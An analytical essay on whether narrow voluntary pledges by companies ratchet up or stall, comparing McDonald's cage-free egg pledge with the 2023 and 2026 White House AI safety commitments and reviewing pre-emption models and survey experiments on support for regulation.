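# Do narrow first commitments by technology companies ratchet up or stall?

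## What counts as a first commitment and how its outcome can be judged

Companies that face criticism or the prospect of a new law often respond with a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise to do something the law does not require. Campaign groups and governments have sought such promises on farm animals, online privacy, hate speech on social media and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Many of these promises are small and specific. People who want companies to do much more disagree about whether small promises make larger ones more likely.

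In September 2015 the restaurant chain McDonald's promised that within ten years its nearly 16,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada would use only eggs from cage-free hens. At the time, its American business bought about two billion eggs a year, of which a little over 13 million, well under one per cent, were cage-free (McDonald's 2015). On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies made a joint set of promises to the White House. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. According to the White House's summary, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) examined that week, they promised that both their own staff and outsiders would test the security of their AI systems before the public could use them.

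The egg promise has a quantity, a date and a place, so anyone with the purchasing records could check it. The testing promise is looser. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* contains the full text, which commits the companies to red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, with attention to weapons, hacking and a model's capacity to copy itself. It sets no pass mark or deadline, and it applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" means the frontier as it stood in July 2023 or one that moves with the industry. The first reading covers most serious models since then, but under the second, a company one step behind the leader may never have to test a model.

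### The promise and what can follow it

A *first commitment* is a public promise by a company that is narrow in scope, is not required by law, and concerns a matter on which the company had promised nothing specific before. McDonald's also declared in 2015 that animal welfare had always been important to it, but that statement does not count as an earlier promise because it is too vague for anyone to show that the company had broken it.

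"First" is harder to define. In 2000 McDonald's USA adopted a standard that gave hens more space than the industry norm. The 2015 pledge was therefore a second step if the subject is hen housing in general, but a first step if it is cages. On the broader reading, the case already looks like a small promise that grew. The narrower reading seems the better measure, because the 2000 standard dealt with space per bird, but the choice makes a fair difference to how the case is judged.

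A company can make a first commitment alone, to its customers, often after pressure from campaigners. An industry body can also write a code for its members. The seven AI companies moved towards this in 2023 by promising to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. A third route is for a group of firms to make a promise jointly with a government, as happened in July 2023 and again on 29 September 2026, when six companies signed what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary commitments to AI safety practices. The route affects who is still there to complain later. Animal groups that win an egg pledge often track it afterwards, but a government that receives a joint pledge may lose the next election. The Biden administration, which received the 2023 promises, left office eighteen months later.

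A first commitment can have three outcomes. In a *ratchet*, duties that are broader, stricter or more binding follow the first commitment and prove hard to reverse. In a *ceiling*, the company keeps its promise and nothing further follows, or the promise weakens the demand for more. In *cover*, the company improves its reputation or political position, but its conduct changes little.

### Why anyone compares hens with AI models

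In 2023 Jamie Harris, who had studied the history of several social movements, argued that people working on AI safety could learn from corporate campaigns for animals, which had won roughly 3,000 company policies on animal welfare in a decade. AI safety had policy researchers and protesters demanding a moratorium, but Harris saw almost nobody working between those extremes, and no organisation with permanent staff who picked a company, made a specific demand and kept up the pressure.

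Tyler Johnston, who had recently left a job running such campaigns at The Humane League, an animal charity, agreed about the gap but doubted that the method would transfer so easily. In his experience, a food company gives in once the campaign threatens to cost it at least as much as the concession would. Switching to cage-free eggs raises the price of one ingredient by a modest percentage, so the cost of conceding is limited. There may be no such limit on the cost of slowing down for an AI company that fears falling behind its rivals. Harris replied that a race also makes each small disruption more expensive for the company, which helps the campaigner, and Johnston acknowledged that this had made him less certain.

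Johnston also worried that the wording of the AI pledges, including the White House set, resembled food companies' vague promises to care about animals. He observed that food companies make those promises readily but resist promising to meet a named certification standard, because a concrete promise exposes them to liability. He suggested a remedy from the chicken campaigns, in which companies had promised to use whichever slower-growing breeds a certifier approved once it finished its research. An AI company could likewise promise to run whatever tests a trusted outside body approved, even before the tests were settled.

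In 2024 Johnston founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger self-governance by AI companies and is modeled on the cage-free campaigns. Its first target was Cognition, a start-up that sells an autonomous coding agent and had published no safety policy. The Midas Project demanded that it publish one based on risk evaluations, as larger developers had. Johnston deliberately chose a small company, pointing out that animal groups had started by getting local restaurants to drop foie gras and had worked up to McDonald's. One reader objected that Cognition built its product on other companies' models, so most of the danger lay with firms the campaign wasn't targeting. This is a problem for any strategy that starts with small wins, because the company easiest to persuade may not be the one that poses the most danger.

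Some AI activists reject the approach outright and regard testing policies as "safety washing". Animal advocates have been having this argument for longer. *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* (Harris et al., 2022) describes the animal rights advocate Gary Francione's view that news of reforms persuades people that farms now treat animals better than they had thought, which lowers their opposition to farming. He also argues that the campaigns reinforce the idea that animals are property. The paper draws an analogy to the death penalty, where some evidence suggests that regulation made jurors more willing to impose it by easing their sense of responsibility.

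Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how moral concern spreads, has catalogued the evidence for and against the idea that early reforms build momentum. In favour, it notes that companies adopted cage-free policies in 2015 and 2016 at around the same time as commitments to end the culling of chicks and policies on chickens raised for meat. It also notes that British abolitionists won a ban on the slave trade and then turned to slavery itself. Against, it notes that a company may resist further reform after a change that greatly improved its image and cost it little. The institute also cites a 2017 poll in which 75% of American adults said that the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, although less than 1% of the country's farmed animals live outside factory farms. The poll shows that many people are comfortable with what they buy because of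 a false belief, but it cannot show that corporate pledges are the cause.

Most of the researchers whose views the institute describes thought momentum probably outweighed complacency, though the institute adds that those who had worked on reforms might be biased toward that view. Part of the dispute comes from people having different goals. The institute considers the case for momentum stronger for further welfare reforms than for a fall in the number of animals people eat. An advocate who wants better barns can therefore conclude that commitments ratcheted up over the same ten years in which an advocate who wants no barns thinks they stalled. People who want better tests of AI models and people who want companies to stop building the models can disagree in the same way.

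### Four ways to grow

A commitment can grow in *scope*, by addressing more subjects; in *stringency*, by setting a higher standard; in *coverage*, by binding more companies; and in *bindingness*, by gaining stronger enforcement. These often change independently.

McDonald's (2024) reported in February 2024 that it had met its American egg pledge two years early, and paNOW's *McDonald's Canada uses Canadian Free-Run Eggs* (2024) reports that the Canadian business met its own a year early. Campaigners at Humane World for Animals welcomed the American result and asked for a global cage-free pledge and for pork from farms without gestation crates, the narrow stalls that confine pregnant sows. The operator of McDonald's restaurants in Brazil had already completed the switch to cage-free eggs. So the company had kept its promise and the practice had spread to another country, but McDonald's still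 had not made the global pledge that campaigners wanted.

The AI commitments have followed a less clear pattern. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for a second group of companies that September, covered more companies but still applied only to models beyond the frontier, and the commitments did not expand in any other way. The September 2026 accord contrasts more sharply. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. By early December the signatories had agreed dates. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists an external auditor and an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and a board-level compliance review that the companies only "aim"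 to hold by that same January date.

That is more stringent than the July 2023 text, which involved outside experts in testing models but no outside auditor of the company. Coverage fell, however. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are on both lists, but Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection are missing from the later one, which adds Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Scope looks narrower too, since the 2023 text also dealt with labelling AI-generated images and sound and with research on bias. Bindingness has hardly changed, because the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord is strictly a new promise to a different administration, so it counts only loosely as growth of the old one.

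### Telling the outcomes apart

To classify the outcome of a first commitment, an observer needs to choose a fixed period and check what followed the pledge in that period, whether the company behaved differently, and whether demand for a law rose or fell.

| Outcome | What follows within the period | The company's conduct | Demand for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | The company or its rivals take on further duties and do not withdraw them | Changes, and goes on changing beyond the first promise | Holds or rises, or a law passes |
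| Ceiling | No further duty of any weight | Changes as far as the promise required, then stops | Often flat or falling |
| Cover | Perhaps more announcements, but no new duty that outsiders could check | Changes little | Falls, or opponents of a law cite the promise |

The period for judging a commitment has to suit the promise. Nobody could have judged a ten-year egg pledge after three years, but two or three years is a long time for an AI testing pledge because companies replace their models so quickly. It is also best to set the period before looking at the record. Some further duty eventually follows almost any promise, so an observer who can keep extending the deadline will almost always find a ratchet.

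A first commitment that goes no further may still have changed what the company does, or it may only protect the company from criticism. Telling the two apart requires comparing the company's conduct before and after the promise, because a company that promises what it already does can keep its word without changing anything. OpenAI introduced the 2023 commitments partly as governance practices it would "continue to pilot and refine", which suggests that at least some of the promised work was already under way. Organisational researchers call a gap between stated policy and daily practice decoupling, and it is easiest to miss when the policy is vague.

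Demand for a law is the hardest of the three to judge. Bills, polls and lobbying positions give some indication, but they also respond to accidents and elections. Theorists use the term "pre-emption by self-regulation" for voluntary action that aims to reduce demand for a law, and the AI pledges are ambiguous evidence for it. In 2023 the companies stated that they intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. That could mean the promises were meant to lead to legislation or to take its place. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the 2026 accord came while calls for tighter guardrails were mounting, and Duball reports that the United States will stay with self-regulation. This timing fits pre-emption, but it fits equally well with a government that never wanted to legislate.

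### Problems of inference

Even clear results on all three observations can't establish that the pledge caused the change, because nobody can observe the same company without its pledge. McDonald's attributed its 2015 decision to its customers' changing expectations. If those expectations were shifting anyway, some of the two billion eggs would have come from cage-free farms without the pledge. The tiny starting share makes it unlikely that the whole change would have happened anyway, but it can't be used to work out how much of the change the pledge caused.

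Comparing companies that pledged with companies that did not introduces selection bias. Companies volunteer when a promise requires little of them or when their reputation is worth protecting. Campaigners select as well. *Better for Animals*, Animal Charity Evaluators' September 2025 review of the evidence, describes the best targets as large consumer-facing companies that care about their public image and have made few or no earlier pledges, and the best demands as simple ones that an auditor can verify. A record built from such cases will overstate how well the method works. It provides little evidence about a company that sells to other businesses, or about a demand as technical as a dangerous-capability test.

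Most of the information about what happened after a commitment comes from the companies themselves. McDonald's announced its own success, and OpenAI (2025) wrote its own progress report on its safety promises before that year's AI summit in Paris. Faunalytics' *2025 Cage-Free Deadline Looms For U.S. Restaurants* describes an assessment based entirely on companies' public reports. Its research team tried to contact every restaurant company it covered, but many never replied. As of September 2025, Animal Charity Evaluators found no reported progress on 643 of the 1,116 cage-free commitments due by the end of that year. Some of those companies may have been buying cage-free eggs without saying so, and public reports cannot distinguish them from companies that had given up. In AI, even the standard can be unpublished. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models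 in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot check a company's conduct against it.

Laws passed while a pledge is running also make its outcome harder to judge. Several American states have passed cage-free laws, and a farm that rebuilds its barns to comply with one can sell the same eggs to a restaurant chain that has pledged to go cage-free. Leaders in the animal movement believe that corporate campaigns helped make such laws possible, and Animal Charity Evaluators think this likely, though the evidence is mostly the judgment of people who ran or funded the campaigns. If they are right, the laws are part of what the pledges achieved, and a study that subtracts the effect of the laws will understate the ratchet. If the laws would have passed anyway, a study that includes their effect will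 overstate what the pledges achieved, because farmers would have had to rebuild their barns without them.

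## Models of why firms make early pledges

Economists who study pollution built most of the formal theory of early pledges. By the 1990s many companies were cutting emissions further than any law required, which was hard to explain because restraint costs money and a firm can usually wait until it is forced to act. Thomas Lyon argued in the magazine Regulation (2003) that restraint pays mainly because it gives a firm influence over future regulation. He thought two popular explanations, that cutting pollution also cuts waste and that customers pay more for clean products, had only modest effects. He described an environmental group's project with Dow Chemical that cut toxic emissions at one plant by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to do something similar, and none accepted.

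### Restraint that keeps opponents at home

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned this idea into a three-step game. The firms in an industry first choose how far to restrain themselves. Citizens who want more restraint see that level and decide whether to organise, which takes time and money whatever the outcome. If they organise, they and the industry lobby over a law, and their lobbying determines a mandatory standard. If they don't, the voluntary level stands. The firms can predict how citizens will respond, so they offer the smallest restraint that makes organising not worthwhile, as long as this costs them less than the law would.

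Suppose a law would require 10 units of restraint, each unit is worth 10 to citizens, and organising to get the law costs them 30. Without a pledge, citizens organise, because the law is worth 100 to them. If the firm pledges 7 units, a law would add only three more, worth 30, which equals the cost of organising. Assuming citizens don't organise when the two are equal, the firm has no reason to pledge 8. If organising costs only 10, a pledge of 7 is too small to stop them, and the firm must pledge 9.

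The same model produces both a ceiling and a ratchet. At an organising cost of 30, the firm keeps its promise and pledges nothing further. If campaigners later build a membership and their cost falls to 10, the pledge rises to 9. The first pledge does not cause the second, because pledges in the game do not lower the cost of organising. In practice, a pledge could lower or raise that cost. Lyon pointed out that activists who accept a pledge save the political resources a fight would have used, and may hope to build on the industry's efforts later. But supporters who think the problem is over may leave. If that raised the cost to 40, a pledge of 6 would be enough, and a firm that could lower its pledge would do so.

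Maxwell and his co-authors identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once one counts what both sides would have spent on politics. In the example, if restraint costs the firm half the square of its level, the law would cost it 50 and the pledge of 7 costs it 24.5, a saving of 25.5. Citizens get 70 from the pledge, the same as they would have got from the law, which is worth 100 to them minus the 30 they would have spent on organising. Nobody is worse off, but only the firm gains. The calculation also leaves out anyone who is not a player in the model. If the citizens are campaigning on behalf of hens, the hens get 7 units of restraint instead of 10 and do not benefit from what the campaigners save.

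### When the law might not pass

Bills often fail. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) gave the law a fixed chance of passing once citizens organise. The pledge that keeps citizens from organising equals the legal standard minus a discount. The discount is the cost of organising divided by the law's chance of passing and, in the example, also by the value of a unit. With an organising cost of 30 and a 50% chance that the law passes, the pledge falls from 7 to 4.

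It is tempting to conclude that a likelier law always produces a bigger pledge. Segerson (2018), in a review of research on regulatory threats, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat. The 2004 model supports this only in part, because the firm can also decline to pledge and take its chances with the law. With an organising cost of 10, the choice looks like this:

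| Chance that the law passes | Pledge needed to keep citizens home | Cost of that pledge | Average cost of taking the chance | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 2 | 2 | 6.25 | Pledges 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 8 | 32 | 25 | Makes no pledge |
| Certain | 9 | 40.5 | 50 | Pledges 9 |

When a law is unlikely, a small pledge satisfies citizens. When a law is certain, the firm will have to spend the money anyway and saves a little by moving first. In between, the firm has less reason to pledge, because the pledge is expensive and the law may never come. Better organisation among citizens can therefore discourage a pledge. With an even chance of a law, a fall in organising costs from 30 to 10 replaces a pledge of 4 with no pledge at all. Citizens instead fight for a law that delivers 10 half the time, which is more restraint on average but much less certain.

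The firm may also not know how much it costs citizens to organise. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 20, 30 or 40, and a law is certain once they organise. A pledge of 8 stops them from organising and costs the firm 32. A pledge of 7 costs less if they don't organise, but a third of the time they do, which brings its average cost to 33. The firm therefore pledges 8, one more than it would if it knew the cost of organising was 30. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that this uncertainty helps explain why American companies were pledging to cut greenhouse gases while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. But uncertainty doesn't always raise the pledge. If the chance that organising costs 20 is only a quarter, the firm pledges 7 and accepts the risk.

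That gamble fails when citizens organise despite the pledge and a law passes. In a historical record this would look just like a ratchet, although the firm was trying to prevent the law and misjudged its opponents. A pledge followed by a law is therefore weak evidence that the pledge helped bring the law about.

All of these games have a fixed order of moves, but in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad 2015) a firm and a regulator can each act at any time. Regulation is expensive to administer, so the regulator prefers to wait if a pledge is likely. The firm prefers to do nothing and pledges only if it expects regulation. Neither can settle on a predictable plan, so each moves at a random time, and the chance of a pledge is just high enough to keep the regulator waiting. If the firm's restraint is worth 10 a year to the regulator, administering a rule costs 2 a year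 and the regulator discounts the future at 5% a year, a chance of roughly one in five each year is enough. If administration costs 5 a year, about one in twenty is enough. Higher administration costs therefore delay pledges and, surprisingly, make public regulation a more likely outcome.

When the model includes activists who can boycott the firm, a boycott makes a pledge more likely if there is no regulator. If there is one, a boycott makes public regulation more likely and leaves the rate of pledging unchanged. Egorov and Harstad mention cases of both outcomes. Shell dropped its plan to sink an old oil storage platform in 1995 after two months of Greenpeace protest, during which sales at its German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%. Years of boycotts over Nestlé's marketing of infant formula brought no credible voluntary action, and governments intervened instead. The model is more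 useful for explaining when firms make pledges than whether those pledges grow, because a pledge in it is irreversible and ends the game.

The 2004 model also treats voluntary restraint as an investment the firm cannot undo. This assumption fits a rebuilt barn, but a company can quickly revise a policy document. Both models probably overstate how long gains from written policies will last.

### Agreements that a regulator negotiates

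*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) distinguishes three arrangements. In a unilateral agreement, firms announce a pledge themselves. In a negotiated agreement, a regulator and a firm or industry group set the goals together. In a public voluntary programme, the regulator sets the goals and firms that join get technical help or good publicity.

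The threat of a law has its simplest effect on negotiated agreements. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator bargaining with one firm while a law remains possible. In the model, some agreement always leaves both better off than waiting for the legislature, and a more likely law generally makes the agreed terms stricter. A firm that expects no law has little reason to concede much. If a law is probable enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but it may not.

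Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, model a firm that has already made its own pledge when talks with the regulator begin. The regulator can make a law more likely, for instance by gathering evidence for legislators, but this work takes resources, so she does more of it when she has more to gain from the law. An early pledge reduces that gain, so she prepares a weaker case, and the firm enters the talks facing less threat of a law.

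Using the earlier numbers, suppose that the regulator would work hard enough to give a law an even chance of passing if the firm did nothing, that her costs rise with the square of the law's chance of passing, and that she can push the firm to the most restraint it will accept. The two sides then agree on restraint of about 7.1. If the firm first voluntarily adopts restraint of 2, the chance of a law falls to about a third and they agree on about 5.9. The early pledge makes the final agreement weaker by more than one unit, but an observer who saw a pledge of 2 grow into an agreement at 5.9 would call it a ratchet.

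If the regulator cannot negotiate and can only seek a law, the same early pledge improves welfare, because the public keeps the two units even when the law fails. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that a ban on such agreements would help a weak negotiator and hurt a strong one. Firms pledge ahead of talks only when they expect a tough negotiator, so a regulator might take a generous early offer as a sign of her own strength. The results depend especially on the assumption that the regulator's work changes the chance of a law. If it changes the law's strictness instead, early pledges do not affect welfare.

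Public voluntary programmes often have a different origin. Lyon and Maxwell's 2000 paper traces the American climate programmes of the 1990s to a failed energy tax. The Clinton administration proposed the tax in early 1993 and gave up by June, after a coalition of some 1,400 lobbies fought it. In October it announced a plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes, which offered companies help such as free software and case studies on saving energy. The environmental officials interviewed for the paper used these programmes because they had no legal authority to do more, and did not describe regulatory threats as important to them.

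Governments sponsored pledges of this kind when they were already unable to pass a law, so the pledges did not pre-empt one. Lyon thought the programmes could still do harm, because an industry that expects a mild voluntary scheme if a bill fails has more reason to spend money on defeating the bill.

### How a first pledge could lead to a second

In the models so far, a pledge grows only when something outside it changes. Other arguments try to show how the pledge itself could cause further growth. (Psychologists' foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people likelier to agree to a bigger one, is a separate idea about individuals.)

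Compliance may become cheaper once a company has suppliers, records and trained staff in place. In the basic game, lower costs raise the pledge only by raising the standard that citizens could hope to get through law. The firm offers 7 because that is enough to keep citizens from campaigning for a law, and as long as the law they could expect stayed the same, it would offer 7 even if 8 became easy. If experience cuts the firm's costs by a sixth, the standard that best balances costs and benefits rises from 10 to 12, and the firm has to raise its pledge from 7 to 9. This happens only if lawmakers learn that costs have fallen, so a firm that wants no further duties has a reason not to disclose how easy the first one was.

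Some firms make early pledges to show lawmakers that stricter rules are feasible. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and margins were low. After new evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, it volunteered to stop making them by 1999. By June 1990, governments had tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on these chemicals, from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000. Lyon argues in *Regulation* that DuPont's promise showed regulators that substitutes were feasible, and that it was more convincing than lobbying because DuPont was putting its own business at stake. DuPont also led the field in substitutes, so the stricter treaty hurt its rivals more. Governments might have tightened the treaty because of the new evidence alone, but DuPont clearly had a commercial interest in stricter rules for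 its rivals.

Lyon contrasts this with Responsible Care, a safety programme that the American chemical industry adopted after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the trade association had to join. A former president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate", and one of its main aims was to prevent government intervention. When a whole industry pledges together, no member gains an advantage over another, and all benefit if no law follows. A single firm that can comply more cheaply than its competitors, however, may want the law. On this theory, ratchets should begin with individual firms that have a cost advantage, and joint pledges should tend to stall.

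Governments can create that interest deliberately. The George W. Bush administration promised firms credit for early cuts in greenhouse gases if limits ever became mandatory. The credits would be worthless without a law, so every firm that earned them had a reason to support one. Lyon thought the scheme would be expensive to run and open to inflated claims. He also noticed that it worked against the administration's other policy of seeking voluntary pledges to reduce demand for a law. Alcoa, which had cut its emissions by 22.5% from 1990 levels, testified in favour of climate legislation and wanted any allocation of permits to reflect past progress.

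A pledge may also create staff whose job is to carry it out. An animal welfare officer or a model-testing team will know where the first promise falls short, and may have a professional interest in extending it. There is little theory about this effect. Kirkebø and Langford, in *The Commitment Curve*, list "enlightened corporate insiders" among possible reasons for stronger standards, but do not test their influence. Such staff also depend on the company for their budget, so the company can reduce their mandate as easily as expand it.

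Kirkebø and Langford scored 98 international standards on business and human rights, adopted between 1976 and 2015, for the range of rights each covered and for accountability, such as independent certification or a complaints procedure. When the two scores are plotted against each other, most of the standards lie on or below a downward-sloping curve. Some cover many rights and some have strong accountability, but none scores highly on both. Kirkebø and Langford favour cost as the explanation. A company can afford to endorse a long list of rights that nobody can hold it to, or to accept inspection on a few. Of 35 standards that companies adopted without other parties, 17 included certification, which can help to sell a product, and only two included a complaints procedure.

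The "commitment curve" describes a limit on what companies will accept at one time, rather than a path along which they advance. The curve shifted outwards when the two researchers added revised standards to the originals. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies were 20 pages long in 1976 and mentioned only one right, to join a trade union. The 2011 edition was 95 pages long and drew on four human rights treaties. Across the whole set of standards, most of the change was in accountability. Once the analysis allowed for other features, newer standards covered, if anything, a slightly narrower range of rights.

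This is the best evidence among these arguments that commitments grow, but the scores measure only written promises, so a standard that every signatory ignored could still score well. Sponsors revise only the standards they still care about, so neglected ones never get a second edition. Outside pressure may also contribute more to a standard's growth than its first edition does, and the researchers say they can hardly separate changing values from changing costs with their data.

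### Empty promises and lone pledgers

The pre-emption models all assume that citizens can see what the firm does. In a 1977 paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a reason to doubt this. They argued that organisations adopt the policies and offices that society expects of them because looking proper brings support. These structures often get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep them separate from it, which is called decoupling, and discourage close inspection. Decoupling can happen without a deliberate lie, as when managers adopt a policy in good faith but never give anyone the authority or money to apply it.

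In the worked example, a firm that decouples by announcing 7 and delivering 2 pays 2 instead of 24.5. If citizens find out, a law is worth 80 to them and they organise, which costs the firm 50. Ignoring any extra penalty for having lied, cheating still costs the firm less on average than keeping its promise whenever the chance of discovery is below about 47%. The model therefore predicts that firms will tend to use a promise nobody can check as cover for doing less, even when the threat of a law is strong. A stronger threat might even make matters worse by persuading more firms to announce something quickly.

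The other obstacle is a collective-action problem among competing firms. When citizens don't press for regulation, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing to prevent that pressure, so each would like the others to bear the cost. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make a negotiated agreement among several firms less likely. It can also weaken an agreement that does go ahead. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) found that when a regulator bargains with several firms, the one most hostile to regulation essentially determines the result. A government that insists on including every large company may therefore end up with terms acceptable to the most reluctant one.

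A firm that pledges alone may lose business to rivals that don't, an argument Anthropic has made about its own safety policy. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a firm that is losing business can respond in opposite ways. It can press for a rule that binds its rivals, as DuPont could because a treaty already existed, or it can relax its own promise. Kirkebø and Langford give two examples of the second response. Western oil and mining companies supported a transparency initiative until its duties were to shift from host governments to them, and fear that non-Western companies would not comply helped produce a weaker standard. In forestry, companies that disliked a demanding certification scheme set up easier ones of their own. The theory suggests that early pledgers will push for more when a binding rule is within reach, and will otherwise try to get out of their pledges.

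Several of these models can account for the same pledge, so the useful observations are those that would count against one of them.

| Model | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption with costly organising | The pledge stops just short of provoking a campaign, and rises if campaigning gets cheaper | Pledges keep growing while campaigners weaken and no law is in prospect |
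| Pre-emption when a law may fail | Firms pledge when a law is unlikely or nearly certain, and may refuse in between | Pledges rise steadily with the chance of a law, with no gap in the middle |
| Waiting game | With an active regulator, boycotts bring regulation more often than pledges | Boycotts leave the rate of regulation unchanged |
| Negotiated agreement | A likelier law produces stricter terms | Terms are just as strict where no law is possible |
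| Early pledge before negotiation | Firms that pledged first obtain softer agreements | Similar firms that pledged first sign stricter ones |
| Raising rivals' costs | Low-cost firms that pledged alone support a law | Those firms oppose a law that would require only what they already do |
| Commitment curve | Standards are broad or strongly enforced, rarely both, and revisions push the limit outwards | Many first editions are both, or revisions bring no gain |
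| Decoupling | Conduct changes least where outsiders cannot check it | Conduct changes as much under promises nobody can check |
| Collective action | Lone pledgers retreat unless rivals become bound too | Lone pledgers keep costly promises for years while rivals make none |

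## Experiments on whether a small pledge changes what people demand

The pre-emption models assume that citizens want a law less once companies have restrained themselves. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018). The bird conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists.

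### Modest pledges by a whole industry

Participants first rated their support for strict regulations, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then read about voluntary steps companies could take and rated the same regulations again. In the packaging example, either half or all of the companies would make containers with either 30% or 70% recycled content. A lower second rating meant that voluntary action had replaced some of the demand for a law.

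Modest programmes lowered support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry joined.

The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each did, as Malhotra (2019) explained in a summary of the study. He used simulations to illustrate what these shifts could mean politically. With no voluntary action, the side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68% of simulated cases. That fell to 16% when all companies took shallow action and to 4% when all took deep action. When only half of the companies acted, the figure fell slightly from 68%. These percentages come from a model of how opinions combine into a political result, so they don't estimate how often real laws fail.

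The weak response to depth is odd. Suppose all packaging companies are the same size and those outside the programme use no recycled plastic. If half of them join and use 70% recycled plastic, the industry average is 35%. If all of them join and use 30%, the average is 30%. The narrow programme uses more recycled plastic but does less to reduce demand for a law. The formal pre-emption model can't explain this, because its citizens care only about how much restraint they get. Malhotra suggested that people may see action by a whole industry as a true substitute for regulation, and concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective.

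Voluntary action can reduce support for a ban without reducing support for a moderate law. Suppose restraint runs from 0, where companies do nothing, to 100, a total ban, and a voter's ideal is 55. With no voluntary action, the voter prefers the ban, 45 points from the ideal, to the status quo, 55 points away. If every company moves to 30, the status quo is only 25 points away and the voter no longer wants the ban. The voter would still support a law that required 60. An industry could therefore avoid a ban and still face a moderate law. Participants also gave up nothing by changing a rating, whereas citizens in the model have to decide whether a campaign is worth their time and money.

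### Pledges by single companies

In 2023 three law professors, Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, described two experiments with more than 2,800 participants, whom they chose to resemble the American population. (ESG, for "environmental, social and governance", is a common label for corporate efforts of this kind.)

In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Some were also told that the company supported a bill to create deposits on plastic bottles, some that it opposed the bill, and the rest nothing about its position. Coca-Cola had supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others, so neither version was false. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but this didn't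 make its position on the bill more persuasive.

Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to make opinion as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have fixed views about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest drop in support on this issue. Participants read real marketing material about Walmart's efforts, with backing from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that they would feel free to oppose it. Support for regulation still rose by about 3 points out of 100, or a seventh of a standard deviation. The rise was about 5 points when the researchers compared the same people's answers before and after.

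The small rise may combine two opposite effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose the regulations, a belief associated with more support for regulation. These readers also tended to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support. If this account is right, only the second effect should remain when a company makes a pledge and then openly fights the law. The Coca-Cola experiment shows little sign of this, since the pledges barely changed how people responded to the company's position.

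Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also found that corporate announcements of politically contested practices, such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, can increase support for laws requiring the same practices. The effect varied with people's politics. Kim and colleagues say earlier evidence on single-company commitments showed a moderate rise in support, particularly among conservatives. A conservative who usually distrusts regulation may take a company's decision as a sign that the rule would be workable.

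| Experiment | Who acts | Law on offer | Change in support for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and colleagues | Half or all of an industry | Strict rules, such as a packaging ban | Falls, most when all companies join |
| Kim and colleagues, plastic waste | Coca-Cola | Bottle deposits | No significant change |
| Kim and colleagues, insecticides | Walmart | A labelling rule, a lawn and garden ban, or a full ban | Rises by about 3 points out of 100 |
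| Kim and colleagues, repeat of the earlier test | All of an industry | The insecticide rule from the earlier test | No significant change in the full sample |
| Dana and Nadler | Companies announcing a new practice | A law requiring that practice | Can rise, depending on politics |

The number of companies that act may explain part of the disagreement. A law would change less after a whole industry has acted than after one company has shown that the change is possible while its rivals remain free to carry on as before. The strictness of the law probably matters too, because a bottle deposit is the kind of moderate rule that the voter in the example would still want after a pledge.

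Neither difference explains the result when the industry-wide test was repeated. Kim and colleagues found no effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points out of 100, a marginally significant result. The repeat used different participants at a later date. By 2023 many people may have assumed that companies were already acting, so they would have learned little from the information. The original estimate may also have been too high. A single repeat isn't conclusive, but it makes a large effect on the general public look unlikely.

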